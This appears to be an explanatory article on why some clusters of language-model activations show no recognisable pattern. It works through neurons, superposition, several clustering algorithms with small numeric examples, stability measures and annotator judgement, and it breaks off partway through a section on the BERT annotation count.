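# Ambiguous activation clusters in language models: why some groups of activations show no recognisable pattern

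## Activations, clusters and what counts as no recognisable pattern

An ambiguous activation cluster is a set of a language model's internal states that an algorithm has grouped as similar, but nobody who inspects them can say what they have in common. Such clusters turn up in interpretability, research into how neural networks turn input text into output text.

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms them in a series of steps called layers, and uses the result to predict words. Researchers can read every intermediate number, but the numbers aren't labelled with meanings. One old way to work out what they mean is to sort similar patterns of numbers into clusters and look at the words behind each cluster. Elman did this with a small network in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), and researchers have since applied the method to full-sized models. Most clusters are easy to name,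 but some have no meaning that people can recognise. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues showed annotators 279 clusters from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the annotators found no meaning in 36 of them.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model given the sentence "Sales rose 9.6 percent" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. A real model would probably cut "9.6" into several pieces, and Dalvi and colleagues averaged the lists for the pieces to get one list per word, but this example treats "9.6" as a single token. The lists then pass through the model's layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module first moves information between tokens, so the list for "9.6"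 comes to reflect the words around it. BERT uses the words on both sides, but most chat models use only the words that came before, so their list for "9.6" cannot reflect a "percent" that follows. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, then processes each token separately.

A neuron multiplies each number in the token's list by a fixed weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and passes the total through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation for that token. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

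Suppose the list for "9.6" is just (2, 1) when it reaches the MLP, and the layer has three neurons. All the numbers here are invented, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

- Neuron 1 has weights 1 and 1 and the constant −1. Its total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so its activation is 2.
- Neuron 2 has weights −1 and 1 and no constant. Its total is −1, so its activation is 0.
- Neuron 3 has weights 0.5 and 1 and no constant. Its total is 1 + 1 = 2, so its activation is 2.

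Written in order, these make the activation vector (2, 0, 2). The same arithmetic on the other tokens might fill a table like this one:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| rose | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| percent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each row is a point in a three-dimensional space, and two tokens are similar when their points lie close together. Suppose "2.4" in another sentence about percentages has the vector (1.9, 0, 2.1). Its squared distance from "9.6" is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whereas the squared distance from "9.6" to "rose" is 6.56. A clustering algorithm would put the two decimals together, and the cluster's centroid would be the average of their vectors, (1.95, 0, 2.05).

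Usage of the word "neuron" varies slightly. Feldhus and Kopf use it only for units inside the MLP, whereas Dalvi and colleagues clustered the outputs of whole layers. Distances and averages are calculated the same way in both cases, so "activation vector" can refer to either. But inside the MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron's number separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation singles out individual positions in the stream of numbers that runs from layer to layer.

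### Whole vectors, or the texts behind one neuron

Researchers cluster two different things, both shown in the table. Some cluster the rows. Dalvi and colleagues took about 210,000 words from news sentences, recorded one vector per word at each layer, and sorted each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters. The method in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) learns a set of reference vectors, assigns every token's vector to the nearest one, and averages each group to get what the paper calls a concept vector.

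Other methods group the texts that strongly activate a single neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes one that runs a large body of text through the model and samples passages at several high percentiles of the neuron's activations. A separate sentence-embedding function then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar passages get similar vectors. An algorithm divides these vectors into a preset number of clusters, and a language model writes a description of each cluster, a step known as automated labelling.

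Researchers measure similarity differently in the two kinds of clustering. When they cluster activation vectors, they compare activations from the model under study, so an ambiguous cluster raises the question of whether the model processes those tokens alike, and if so, in what respect. When they cluster one neuron's texts, they use the neuron only to select the texts and an embedding tool to group them. An ambiguous cluster of this kind contains texts that all made the neuron fire and that the embedding tool placed close together, but in which a reader finds nothing in common. It may reflect the embedding tool more than the neuron.

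A neuron whose texts fall into several clear groups is a different case, because each group can be named. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports something close to this for neuron 2941 in the fifth layer of a Llama model, one of Meta's openly released language models. But one of the neuron's groups contains irregular strings of letters with no obvious base form. If "irregular strings" separates these texts from the others that activate the neuron, the group has a pattern, though an odd one. If the phrase only means that a reader found no pattern in them, the group is ambiguous.

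### A clear cluster and a mixed one

Two of the BERT clusters contain decimal numbers, which are percentages in one and sums of money in the other. The table also includes a mixed cluster, invented for comparison.

| Cluster | Members in context | Shared property |
|---|---|---|
| From BERT | **9.6**%; **2.4** percent | decimals used as percentages |
| From BERT | **9.6** billion Euros; **2.4** million dollars | decimals used for money |
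| Invented | the **harbour** froze; a **brisk** start to trading; she **withdrew** the complaint; a **revised** timetable | none that a reader can state |

The same numerals can appear in both BERT clusters, so a judge who saw only the words, without their sentences, could not tell the two apart. The algorithm builds clusters by merging smaller ones, and one step further up it would merge these two into a single cluster of decimals. A method's resolution is how finely it divides the data, and here the clusters have clear names at both the coarse and the fine resolution.

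"Words from news reports" describes all four members of the invented cluster, but it also describes every other word in the BERT data, which came from news. "Not grammatical words such as *the* or *of*" fails for the same reason, since Dalvi and colleagues removed those words before clustering. A description that fits every member of a cluster is easy to find, and it is little evidence of a pattern unless it also excludes the words outside the cluster.

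A cluster is ambiguous when judges, who may be people or language models, see its members in context but cannot state a shared property that sets them apart from non-members.

Ambiguous clusters are easy to confuse with unassigned points, which some clustering methods leave outside every cluster. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), which clusters concepts rather than activations, lists these points with a dash in place of a cluster number. The algorithm did not group them by similarity, so their lack of a common property is unsurprising, and anyone who pools them and reports an uninterpretable cluster has made a mistake.

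Instability is also separate from the lack of a recognisable pattern. A cluster is stable to the extent that it returns when someone reruns the method with another random start or data order. Two runs might divide the decimals differently, one by use and the other by size, and a judge could still name every group in both. The harbour cluster might come back unchanged ten times and still have no pattern that a judge could recognise.

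Some clusters have a pattern but no ready name. Dalvi and colleagues found one that put *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* together with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. English has no single word for that set, but "family and job roles that BERT associates with women" describes it well enough, so the cluster is not ambiguous. A model might also use a regularity that people cannot put into words. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and Dalvi and colleagues think it plausible that BERT learns relations between words that people cannot grasp. A cluster built on such a relation would still count as ambiguous, even if the model uses it, because the term means only that judges could not state a pattern.

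### How a layer can store properties

The remaining terms describe the way a model holds information, and the three-neuron layer can illustrate all of them. Suppose that percentages make neurons 1 and 3 fire together, as "9.6" did. Ships' names make neurons 1 and 2 fire, and weekdays make neurons 2 and 3 fire. (The pairing scheme follows Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay explainer that uses cats, chairs and bread.)

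A **feature** is a property of the input that the model represents. "Is a percentage" is a feature of this layer, and it corresponds to the direction (1, 0, 1): the further a token's vector extends that way, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing the feature inside the model should change the model's behaviour to match. They also treat the idea that features are straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

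A **polysemantic neuron** responds to several unrelated properties. Neuron 1, for example, fires for percentages and for ships' names. Real cases can be harder to classify. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a Llama neuron that adds the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

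No single neuron in this layer identifies a percentage. Neuron 1's activation alone could indicate either a percentage or a ship, and only neurons 1 and 3 firing together indicate a percentage. Each of the two also helps to encode something else. This is called a distributed representation, an idea that Barez and colleagues trace to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others.

So far the layer has three features and three neurons, and every neuron is already polysemantic. If a fourth feature, legal terms, makes all three neurons fire equally, in the direction (1, 1, 1), the layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The vector (2, 2, 2) could then come from a strongly legal term or from a percentage, a ship and a weekday together, because (1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 2). The encoding works as long as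 few features are present at once.

The toy layer's neurons had several meanings even before the fourth feature was added, so polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues give the same caution when they discuss the hypothesis. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputing that superposition caused the best-known polysemantic neurons.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied one early on to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Suppose a boat is named *Friday* and the token's activations on three neurons are (1, 2, 1). A good SAE for this layer would return two features, ship's name and weekday. For (2, 2, 2) it would return "legal term" alone, because training favours the description with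 fewer features. An ordinary clustering algorithm must put the *Friday* token in one cluster, whether with the ships, with the weekdays or somewhere else.

### Four candidate explanations

If the harbour cluster appears in real data, it has four possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

A cluster may show no recognisable pattern because of the clustering method. An algorithm set to produce 1,000 clusters will produce 1,000, whether or not the data has that many groups, and some may collect activations that didn't fit any other cluster.

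Alternatively, the cluster's members may share a property that the person or labelling model missed because they saw too few examples, looked at the wrong part of the context or had no term for it.

A third possibility is that the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated subjects. The texts that activate it seem to have no common pattern until someone sorts them by subject. A polysemantic neuron can also affect clusters of whole activation vectors. If its activations are much larger than those of its neighbours, it dominates the distances between vectors, and tokens with nothing else in common end up close together.

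Finally, the layer may spread its properties over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Tokens can then lie close together because different sets of features add up to nearly the same vector, as when a legal term and the sum of three unrelated features both produced (2, 2, 2).

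## How clustering methods produce groups, including groups without real boundaries

A clustering method can produce an ambiguous cluster even if the model has stored nothing unusual, because most methods divide any data they are run on, whether or not it contains groups.

Whether a boundary is real depends on what counts as a group. The statistician John Hartigan defined a cluster, without relying on any one algorithm, as a connected region where the data is at least as dense as some chosen level. *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025) restates this definition in an analysis of physics students' essays. If density is pictured as the height of a landscape, two hills are separate clusters when flooding to some level would turn them into two islands. By this definition, a boundary is real when the data thins out between two denser regions.

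### Four methods on the same seven numbers

Activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but clustering methods work the same way in one dimension. Suppose one neuron's activations for seven tokens are 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 and 16. The first three values and the next three form two obvious groups, and 16 stands apart from both.

K-means, which dates from the 1950s, looks for a chosen number of centroids, k, that lie as close as possible to the data. *Principal Graphs and Manifolds* (2008) defines the aim as minimising the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centroid. The algorithm starts with k provisional centroids and repeats two steps until nothing changes. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the average of its points.

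With k = 2 and starting centroids at 1 and 8, the seven numbers divide into {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10, 16}. The centroids move to 2 and 10.75, and the next round changes nothing. The total squared distance from the numbers to their centroids is 40.75. K-means assigns every point to a cluster, and including 16 in the second cluster moves its centroid above 8, 9 and 10, to a value where there is no data.

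The result also depends on where the centroids start. If they start at 10 and 16, the algorithm stops at {1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10} and {16}, with a total of 77.5. This is nearly twice the best possible total, but no single step improves it. Researchers therefore rerun k-means from several random starts and keep the best result. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) used ten starts.

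Bottom-up hierarchical clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until the chosen number remains. With Ward's criterion, the algorithm chooses the merge that adds the least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster's centroid. Merging clusters with n and m members, whose centroids are a distance d apart, adds nm/(n + m) × d² to this total.

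On the seven numbers, the first merges produce {1, 2, 3}, {8, 9, 10} and {16}, with centroids at 2, 9 and 16. Neighbouring centroids are 7 apart, but joining the two triples would add 9/6 × 49 = 73.5 to the within-cluster sum of squares, while joining 16 to {8, 9, 10} adds only 3/4 × 49 = 36.75. Ward's criterion therefore gives the same two clusters as k-means. Merging a stray point into a cluster adds less than merging two larger clusters the same distance apart, so a stray point tends to join a larger cluster before the larger clusters merge with each other.

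Ward clustering also assigns every point to a cluster. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses it as a baseline with 400 clusters, and trains a classifier that assigns each new word to one of them, even if the word is unlike anything in the original data.

The method's main practical limit is memory, because it stores the distance between every pair of points. Dalvi and colleagues estimated that 200,000 BERT vectors would need about 400 gigabytes, so they clustered only a small part of their news text.

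Leader clustering needs one pass through the data. The first point becomes the leader of a region. Each later point joins the nearest leader if it lies within a fixed distance threshold, and otherwise starts a new region as its leader. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, applies this method to language-model activations and calls the leaders exemplars. The method does not minimise any overall total, and the number of regions depends on the data and the threshold.

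The number of regions also depends on the order of the data. Suppose the threshold is 1.5. If the numbers arrive in increasing order, 1 becomes an exemplar and 2 joins it, but 3 is too far from 1 and starts a new region. Likewise, 9 joins 8 but 10 starts a new region, which brings the total to five. If 2 and 9 arrive first, they become exemplars, the numbers on either side join them, and the total is three.

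HDBSCAN, a density-based method, stays close to Hartigan's definition. The user sets the minimum cluster size and how many nearby neighbours a point needs to count as being in a dense place. *Are Economists Open to AI* (2026), which clusters economists' writing, describes the procedure in three steps. The seven numbers can illustrate these steps, with a minimum cluster size of three and a neighbour count of two.

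1. Find each point's core distance, the distance to its second-nearest neighbour. This is 1 for the numbers 2 and 9, and 2 for the numbers 1, 3, 8 and 10. For 16 it is 7.
2. Replace the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: the distance itself and the two core distances. The gap from 10 to 16 grows from 6 to 7, and the gap from 3 to 8 stays at 5. This pushes isolated points further away, so that a thin trail of them cannot join two groups.
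3. Link the points by these distances, then lower the greatest distance that a link may span. Below 7, the number 16 drops off, and because it is alone it counts as noise. Below 5, the other six split into two groups of three. Below 2, both groups dissolve.

HDBSCAN then chooses between one large cluster and two small ones. It converts each distance into a density, 1 divided by the distance, and scores a cluster by adding up the range of densities over which each point stays in it. Each point in {1, 2, 3} stays from 1/5 to 1/2, so that cluster scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and {8, 9, 10} also scores 0.9. A single cluster of all seven points scores 1/7 + 6 × 1/5 = 1.34. The two small clusters total 1.8, so HDBSCAN selects them and leaves 16 unassigned. This score is called stability, but it measures how a cluster persists across density levels within one run, not whether the cluster reappears in another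 run.

| Method | What the user sets | Rule | Places every point? | Result on the seven numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | number of clusters | smallest total squared distance to centroids | yes | {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10, 16} |
| Ward | number of clusters | each merge adds as little squared distance as possible | yes | {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10, 16} |
| Leader clustering | distance threshold | members lie within the threshold of a leader | yes, if necessary in a region of its own | three or five regions, depending on order |
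| HDBSCAN | minimum cluster size and neighbour count | clusters persist over a wide range of densities | no | {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10}, with 16 unassigned |

The choice of clustering algorithm can change how many clusters look meaningful, even on the same real activations. Hawasly and colleagues ran Ward clustering and k-means on the same 245,000 word vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech, with 600 clusters each time. They counted a cluster as aligned when at least 95 percent of its words had the same part of speech. With k-means, 60.2 percent of clusters were aligned, compared with 47.8 percent with Ward clustering. Ward clustering also produced more small clusters and a longer tail of very large ones.

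K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, so it can do worse than other methods when the real groups differ greatly in size. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) compares methods for finding words in speech recordings without transcripts. In any language, a few words are very common and most are rare. Methods that build clusters by merging smaller ones recovered the words better than k-means in all three languages tested. When data contain one huge group and many tiny ones, k-means may split the huge group and combine the tiny ones, and a judge who looks at one of the combined clusters may find no pattern.

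### Splitting a bell curve in two

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at 0 and falls smoothly on both sides, so for any threshold below the peak, the values whose density exceeds it form one unbroken interval. By Hartigan's definition, there is therefore a single cluster.

K-means with k = 2 splits data from a standard normal distribution into two clusters, even though the data contains no separate groups. By symmetry, the boundary falls at 0. The centroid of the right half is the average of the positive values, √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the left centroid is about −0.80. The average squared value is 1 in each half, as it is for the whole distribution, so the variance within each half is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The split therefore reduces the within-cluster variance by about 64 percent.

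The engineer Joel Max worked out these figures in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (1960). He wanted to convert a continuous electrical signal into a fixed number of levels with as little error as possible, which is the problem that k-means solves. His table gives levels at plus and minus 0.7980 and an error of 0.3634.

The boundary at 0 is where activations are densest. Activations of 0.01 and −0.01 are nearly identical but fall into different clusters, while 0.01 and 2.5 share one. A judge trying to say what separates the two clusters will find no natural dividing line.

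A good fit therefore does not show that a cluster is real. If the activations are spread evenly over an interval, splitting them in two leaves 25 percent of the variance, a better fit than the bell curve gives, even though there are no groups. Two real groups, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred at plus and minus 0.87, also have a total variance of 1, and splitting them leaves about 22 percent. The fit differs by only about 3 percentage points between the data with no groups and the data with two.

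A weak fit doesn't show whether the groups are real either. If a bell-shaped cloud is equally wide in all 768 of BERT's dimensions, splitting it in two removes only 0.64/768 of its variance, less than a tenth of one percent, because the split reduces variance along just one direction. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how stretched the cloud is, which is unrelated to whether it contains groups.

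A better test checks whether the data splits more cleanly than a single bell-shaped cloud would. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) analyses the mathematics of one such test, SigClust, which runs k-means with two centroids and compares the share of variance that remains with the share a single bell-shaped cloud would leave. In one dimension that share is 0.36, and only a clearly lower figure counts as evidence of two groups. Passing the test shows only that a single bell-shaped cloud describes the data poorly, so the evenly spread data would also pass easily.

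### Whether activations have gaps between groups

HDBSCAN gives some indication of whether real activations resemble the seven numbers, with gaps, or the bell curve, without them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers averaged the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, over each sentence of its reasoning as it moved through a simple grid world. HDBSCAN left 77.1 percent of the sentence vectors unassigned. The researchers then used k-means with 12 clusters, which assigned every sentence to a cluster. The clusters were useful, since one was more than twice as common when the model settled on an action as at matched positions elsewhere. But most of the sentences across the 12 clusters were ones that HDBSCAN had left unassigned.

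Text embeddings, like activation vectors, are long lists of numbers from a neural network, and clustering them can give very different results depending on how the text is represented. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) ran HDBSCAN on several numerical representations of the same papers. With one embedding model, HDBSCAN found three clusters and left 4.4 percent of the abstracts unassigned. With another model, and the text reduced to short factual statements, it left nearly 74 percent unassigned. According to the paper, the documents lie in a continuous space without clear density gaps, so HDBSCAN either merges the known subject categories or discards their members as noise.

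K-means clusters matched those known categories much better, even though the method forced every document into a cluster. Clusters can therefore be meaningful without gaps between them, just as colour names divide a continuous spectrum. Their edges are arbitrary, though, and members near an edge may have more in common with the next cluster than with their own.

HDBSCAN can label many points as noise even when gaps separate real groups. Density is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, where even a large sample leaves most of the space empty, so the method may discard points from groups that it has too little data to detect. A researcher who reports a high noise figure can reasonably claim that HDBSCAN found no dense groups at those settings, but needs more evidence to claim that the model has none.

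### Too few clusters or too many

A method's resolution strongly affects whether its clusters can be named. With too few clusters, the algorithm merges unrelated groups. With too many, it splits up activations that belong together, and some of the pieces are too small to judge.

Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether each BERT cluster would still be meaningful if merged with its sibling, the cluster that the algorithm would join it to next. The annotators said yes for 142 of 187 clusters. For the other 45, about a quarter, a division one step coarser would have produced a mixture.

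Neither of the two standard tools for choosing the number of clusters worked on BERT. With the elbow method, researchers plot the total squared distance against the number of clusters and look for a bend, after which extra clusters bring little improvement. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, tried it on activations from BERT and similar models and found no bend. The total squared distance kept falling as they added clusters, until many clusters had fewer than five words.

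The bell curve behaves in just this way. Max calculated the best possible error for up to 36 levels:

| Number of groups | Variance left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.118 |
| 8 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.0095 |
| 32 | 0.0025 |

The first doubling of the number of groups divides the error by about 2.75, later doublings divide it by more than three, and the factor approaches four as the number of groups grows. The curve has no bend, or elbow, because the data has no natural number of groups. A missing elbow in real activations could have the same cause, but groups of many sizes, nested inside one another, could also smooth the curve.

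For each point, the silhouette method compares a, its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, with b, its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it approaches 1 for a well-placed point and is negative for a misplaced one. The method selects the number of clusters with the highest average score. Sajjad and colleagues found that 10 clusters scored highest, which is far too few to separate the kinds of words in a language.

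The silhouette can also give a fairly good score to a stray point. In the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10, 16}, the number 16 is on average 7 away from the rest of its cluster and 14 away from the other cluster, so it scores (14 − 7)/14 = 0.5. It scores this well despite belonging to neither group because the silhouette only compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

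Without a reliable rule for choosing the number of clusters, researchers chose it by inspection. Sajjad and colleagues tried every multiple of 200 from 200 to 1,600 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise. They explain that very small clusters mislead because a cluster containing only *good* and *great* matches the category "adjective" perfectly, and many such pairs would make the whole clustering look well explained. Their main trends across layers were similar with 600 clusters, which supports conclusions about layers but does not show that any particular cluster appears at both settings.

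Clustering methods that don't fix the number of clusters in advance still have a resolution, which affects how many clusters they produce. Rumbelow samples activations, measures the distances between them and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of those distances. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, runs of the method produced about 300 regions on average at the eighth percentile and about 4,900 at the second. According to Rumbelow, a coarse region groups activations that share their most heavily weighted feature, and finer regions divide that group by less heavily weighted features.

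HDBSCAN has two such settings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which re-examines the claim that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions, reports 11,760 HDBSCAN runs with different settings on 12 topics. The number of clusters changed with the settings, and very coarse settings could force degenerate results. But the median across topics never fell below 3.5 clusters, so the conclusion that the answers form more than two groups did not depend on one particular choice of settings. Few studies of ambiguous clusters have tested a comparable range of settings.

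Repeatedly splitting clusters can produce groups with no clear difference between them. One analysis of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means to divide a million activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two, five times over, to reach 2,048. Some splits were easy to name. A cluster of nouns divided into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. A cluster of verbs divided less clearly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" all appearing on both sides of the first split.

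The procedure must split every cluster in two at every level, even one that is a single cloud. It cuts such a cloud wherever that reduces the squared distance most, just as it cut the bell curve at zero. The verbs may have been split this way, or they may have divided by something in the surrounding sentences that nobody recognised, because an activation vector reflects a word's context as well as the word. Running a test such as SigClust before each split would help to tell these cases apart by flagging splits that a single cloud could have produced. A language model could usually tell the clusters from decoys, so the clusters as a whole were far from random, but this does not show that each split follows a real boundary.

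### Common offsets and catch-all clusters

Some ambiguous clusters are catch-alls, which are large clusters whose members share little except that they fit nowhere else or are unremarkable. Any of three practices can create them.

Many researchers compare activations by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, because they think of features as directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Activations in the residual stream, however, share a large common offset. Rumbelow notes that unless this offset is removed by centring the activations, it dominates every vector and makes the similarity between any two activations high.

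The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98. If the average activation is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. Without this centring, a loose threshold would put both vectors in the same region, along with nearly all the other activations. Exemplar Partitioning therefore subtracts a fixed centre from every activation and rescales the result to length 1 before comparing angles. The Qwen analysis also centred its activations.

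The offset does not affect ordinary squared distance, which Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT. This distance depends only on the difference between two vectors, and subtracting one from the other cancels a shared offset. Checking whether the activations were centred is therefore useful for interpreting an ambiguous cluster from a cosine-based method, but would help little with the BERT clusters.

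The second practice is to represent each cluster by a running average as data streams in. Each new member moves the average, which changes which activations join the cluster next. Rumbelow found that running averages often produced huge, degenerate regions that took in most of the stream as they converged on the global mean, the average of all activations.

If the average squared distance from an activation to the global mean is V, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen activations is 2V. Activations are therefore typically about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the global mean. Suppose that V is 1 and the distance threshold for joining a cluster is 1.2. If the variation spreads over many dimensions, most distances lie close to these typical values. A cluster centred on a real activation then captures almost no others by chance, because they are about 1.4 away,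 but a cluster centred on the global mean captures nearly all activations, because they are about 1 away.

When a cluster takes in a few dozen varied members, their differences cancel out and its running average moves closer to the global mean. More activations are then close enough to join the cluster, and they pull the average closer still. The procedure alone can therefore produce a cluster with thousands of members and no shared property.

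Rumbelow avoids the drift by fixing each exemplar in place when its region is created. The region's average is stored for later use but doesn't affect which activations join. An exemplar is also a real activation from a known text, whereas an average may be a vector the model never produces. The centroid at 10.75 in the seven-number example has the same defect.

The third practice is to turn the points that clustering left unassigned into a cluster of their own. *SARL* (2026), which groups the steps of a model's reasoning to reward well-organised answers, does this with HDBSCAN's noise points. This may be harmless there, because the method needs a label for every step, but there is no reason to expect the members of that cluster to share a property.

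*Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) avoids a leftover cluster in another way. A second algorithm, trained on the points that HDBSCAN assigned to clusters, gives each noise point the label of its nearest neighbours. On the seven numbers, 16 would join {8, 9, 10}, as it did under k-means. This spreads the stray points among the named clusters and makes each cluster a little less pure. A report on clusters should mention either step, since readers cannot detect it from the final labels alone.

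### Whether a cluster comes back

An ambiguous cluster that disappears when someone reruns the clustering method is hardly worth explaining. Researchers can therefore use stability across reruns to choose which clusters a judge should examine, and they measure this stability in two ways.

*Clozing the Gap* (2026) applies k-means to the tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and compares runs from different random starts using the adjusted Rand index. This index is based on how often two runs agree on whether a pair of tokens belongs in the same cluster. It equals 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. Agreement fell as the number of clusters rose, but it stayed far above 0. Finer clusterings can therefore contain real structure and still include more clusters that depend on the random start.

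The other way scores each cluster separately. Rumbelow proposes a statistic that needs only a single run:

D = log₁₀(size × coherence²)

A region's size is its number of members. Its coherence is the length of the average of its members' vectors, after each vector has been centred and rescaled to length 1. If all the members point the same way, the coherence is 1. Two members at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), average to (0.5, 0.5), so their coherence is about 0.71. If the members point in all directions, their vectors cancel out and the coherence approaches 0.

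Consider two invented regions:

- Region A has 5,000 members and a coherence of 0.2. Then D = log₁₀(5,000 × 0.04) = log₁₀(200) = 2.30.
- Region B has 800 members and a coherence of 0.8. Then D = log₁₀(800 × 0.64) = log₁₀(512) = 2.71.

Region B scores higher although it is less than a sixth of the size, so the statistic predicts that its average direction will change less in a rerun. As in an opinion poll, an average is more reliable when the group is larger and less reliable when its members disagree more. Coherence is squared because disagreement weakens the average twice over. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of D means ten times as much effective data. A region with five members cannot score above log₁₀(5) = 0.70, even if they agree perfectly.

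Rumbelow tested the prediction on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, running five builds on the same text in different orders for each of three thresholds. A matching algorithm paired each region with its closest counterpart in every other build and recorded the cosine similarity between their averages. D correlated with this similarity at about 0.68, where 1 would mean that D ranked the regions perfectly. Depending on the threshold, the average matched similarity was 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest D and 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest.

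Most of the predictive power comes from size. The logarithm of size alone correlated with stability at 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence alone. If Region A had 100,000 members and the same low coherence of 0.2, its D would be 3.60, well above Region B's. A large, mixed region can therefore look very stable, because the average of so many vectors hardly moves between runs. Although a low D is a good reason to set a region aside, a high D is weak evidence that its members share anything.

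The figures also slightly understate the instability. Builds contain different numbers of regions, so some regions have no match in other builds, and the calculation leaves out these missing matches. Rumbelow presents D as a way to rank regions and does not claim it is the probability that a region will reappear.

Even a cluster that returns every time may lack a real boundary. For example, when k-means splits a standard bell curve into two clusters, it puts the centroids near plus and minus 0.80 in every large sample. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* proves a general version of this. If the data comes from a single bell-shaped cloud whose shape meets certain conditions, there is exactly one best pair of centroids, and the pair computed from a sample gets closer to it as the sample grows. More data therefore makes the two clusters more reproducible, even though no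 real boundary separates them.

von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, found the same effect in data of a very different kind. They simulated four systems whose values trace out one connected shape, among them the butterfly-shaped Lorenz system, and ran k-means on 50 simulations of each. The centroids landed in the same regions again and again, far more consistently than randomly chosen points would. A popular rule that combines seven measures of fit recommended between four and eight clusters for data that had only one. HDBSCAN returned a single cluster for every system. It also returned a single cluster, with no unassigned points, for 125,000 recordings of electrical activity in the brains of people at rest, which neuroscientists routinely sort into a handful of distinct states.

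Their data came from simulations and brains, and nobody has shown that language-model activations form one connected shape of this kind. But k-means treats all vectors the same way, so its behaviour carries over to activations. If an ambiguous cluster reappears in ten reruns, the random start probably did not create it. The cluster may still be an arbitrary part of a continuous cloud that k-means divides in the same place each time, with activations on either side of the boundary that no judge could tell apart.

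## How people and language models judge whether a cluster has a pattern

A clustering method doesn't show which of its groups have a meaningful pattern, so a judge has to decide by looking at their members. The judgement depends on which members the judge sees, which answers the judge may give, and how well the judge recognises groups with no pattern. Published estimates of how often clusters are ambiguous range from "rare" to about one in eight, and differences in judging probably explain much of that range.

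### The BERT count

Dalvi and colleagues made one of the earliest careful counts of clusters with a recognisable pattern. They drew 279 clusters at random from the 1,000 in BERT's final layer, and three annotators judged whether each had a pattern. A consolidation step settled their disagreements. The study covered only one layer because annotation is expensive. Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) describe the annotation software in *ConceptX* and mention six linguists, so the three annotators may have come from a larger pool.

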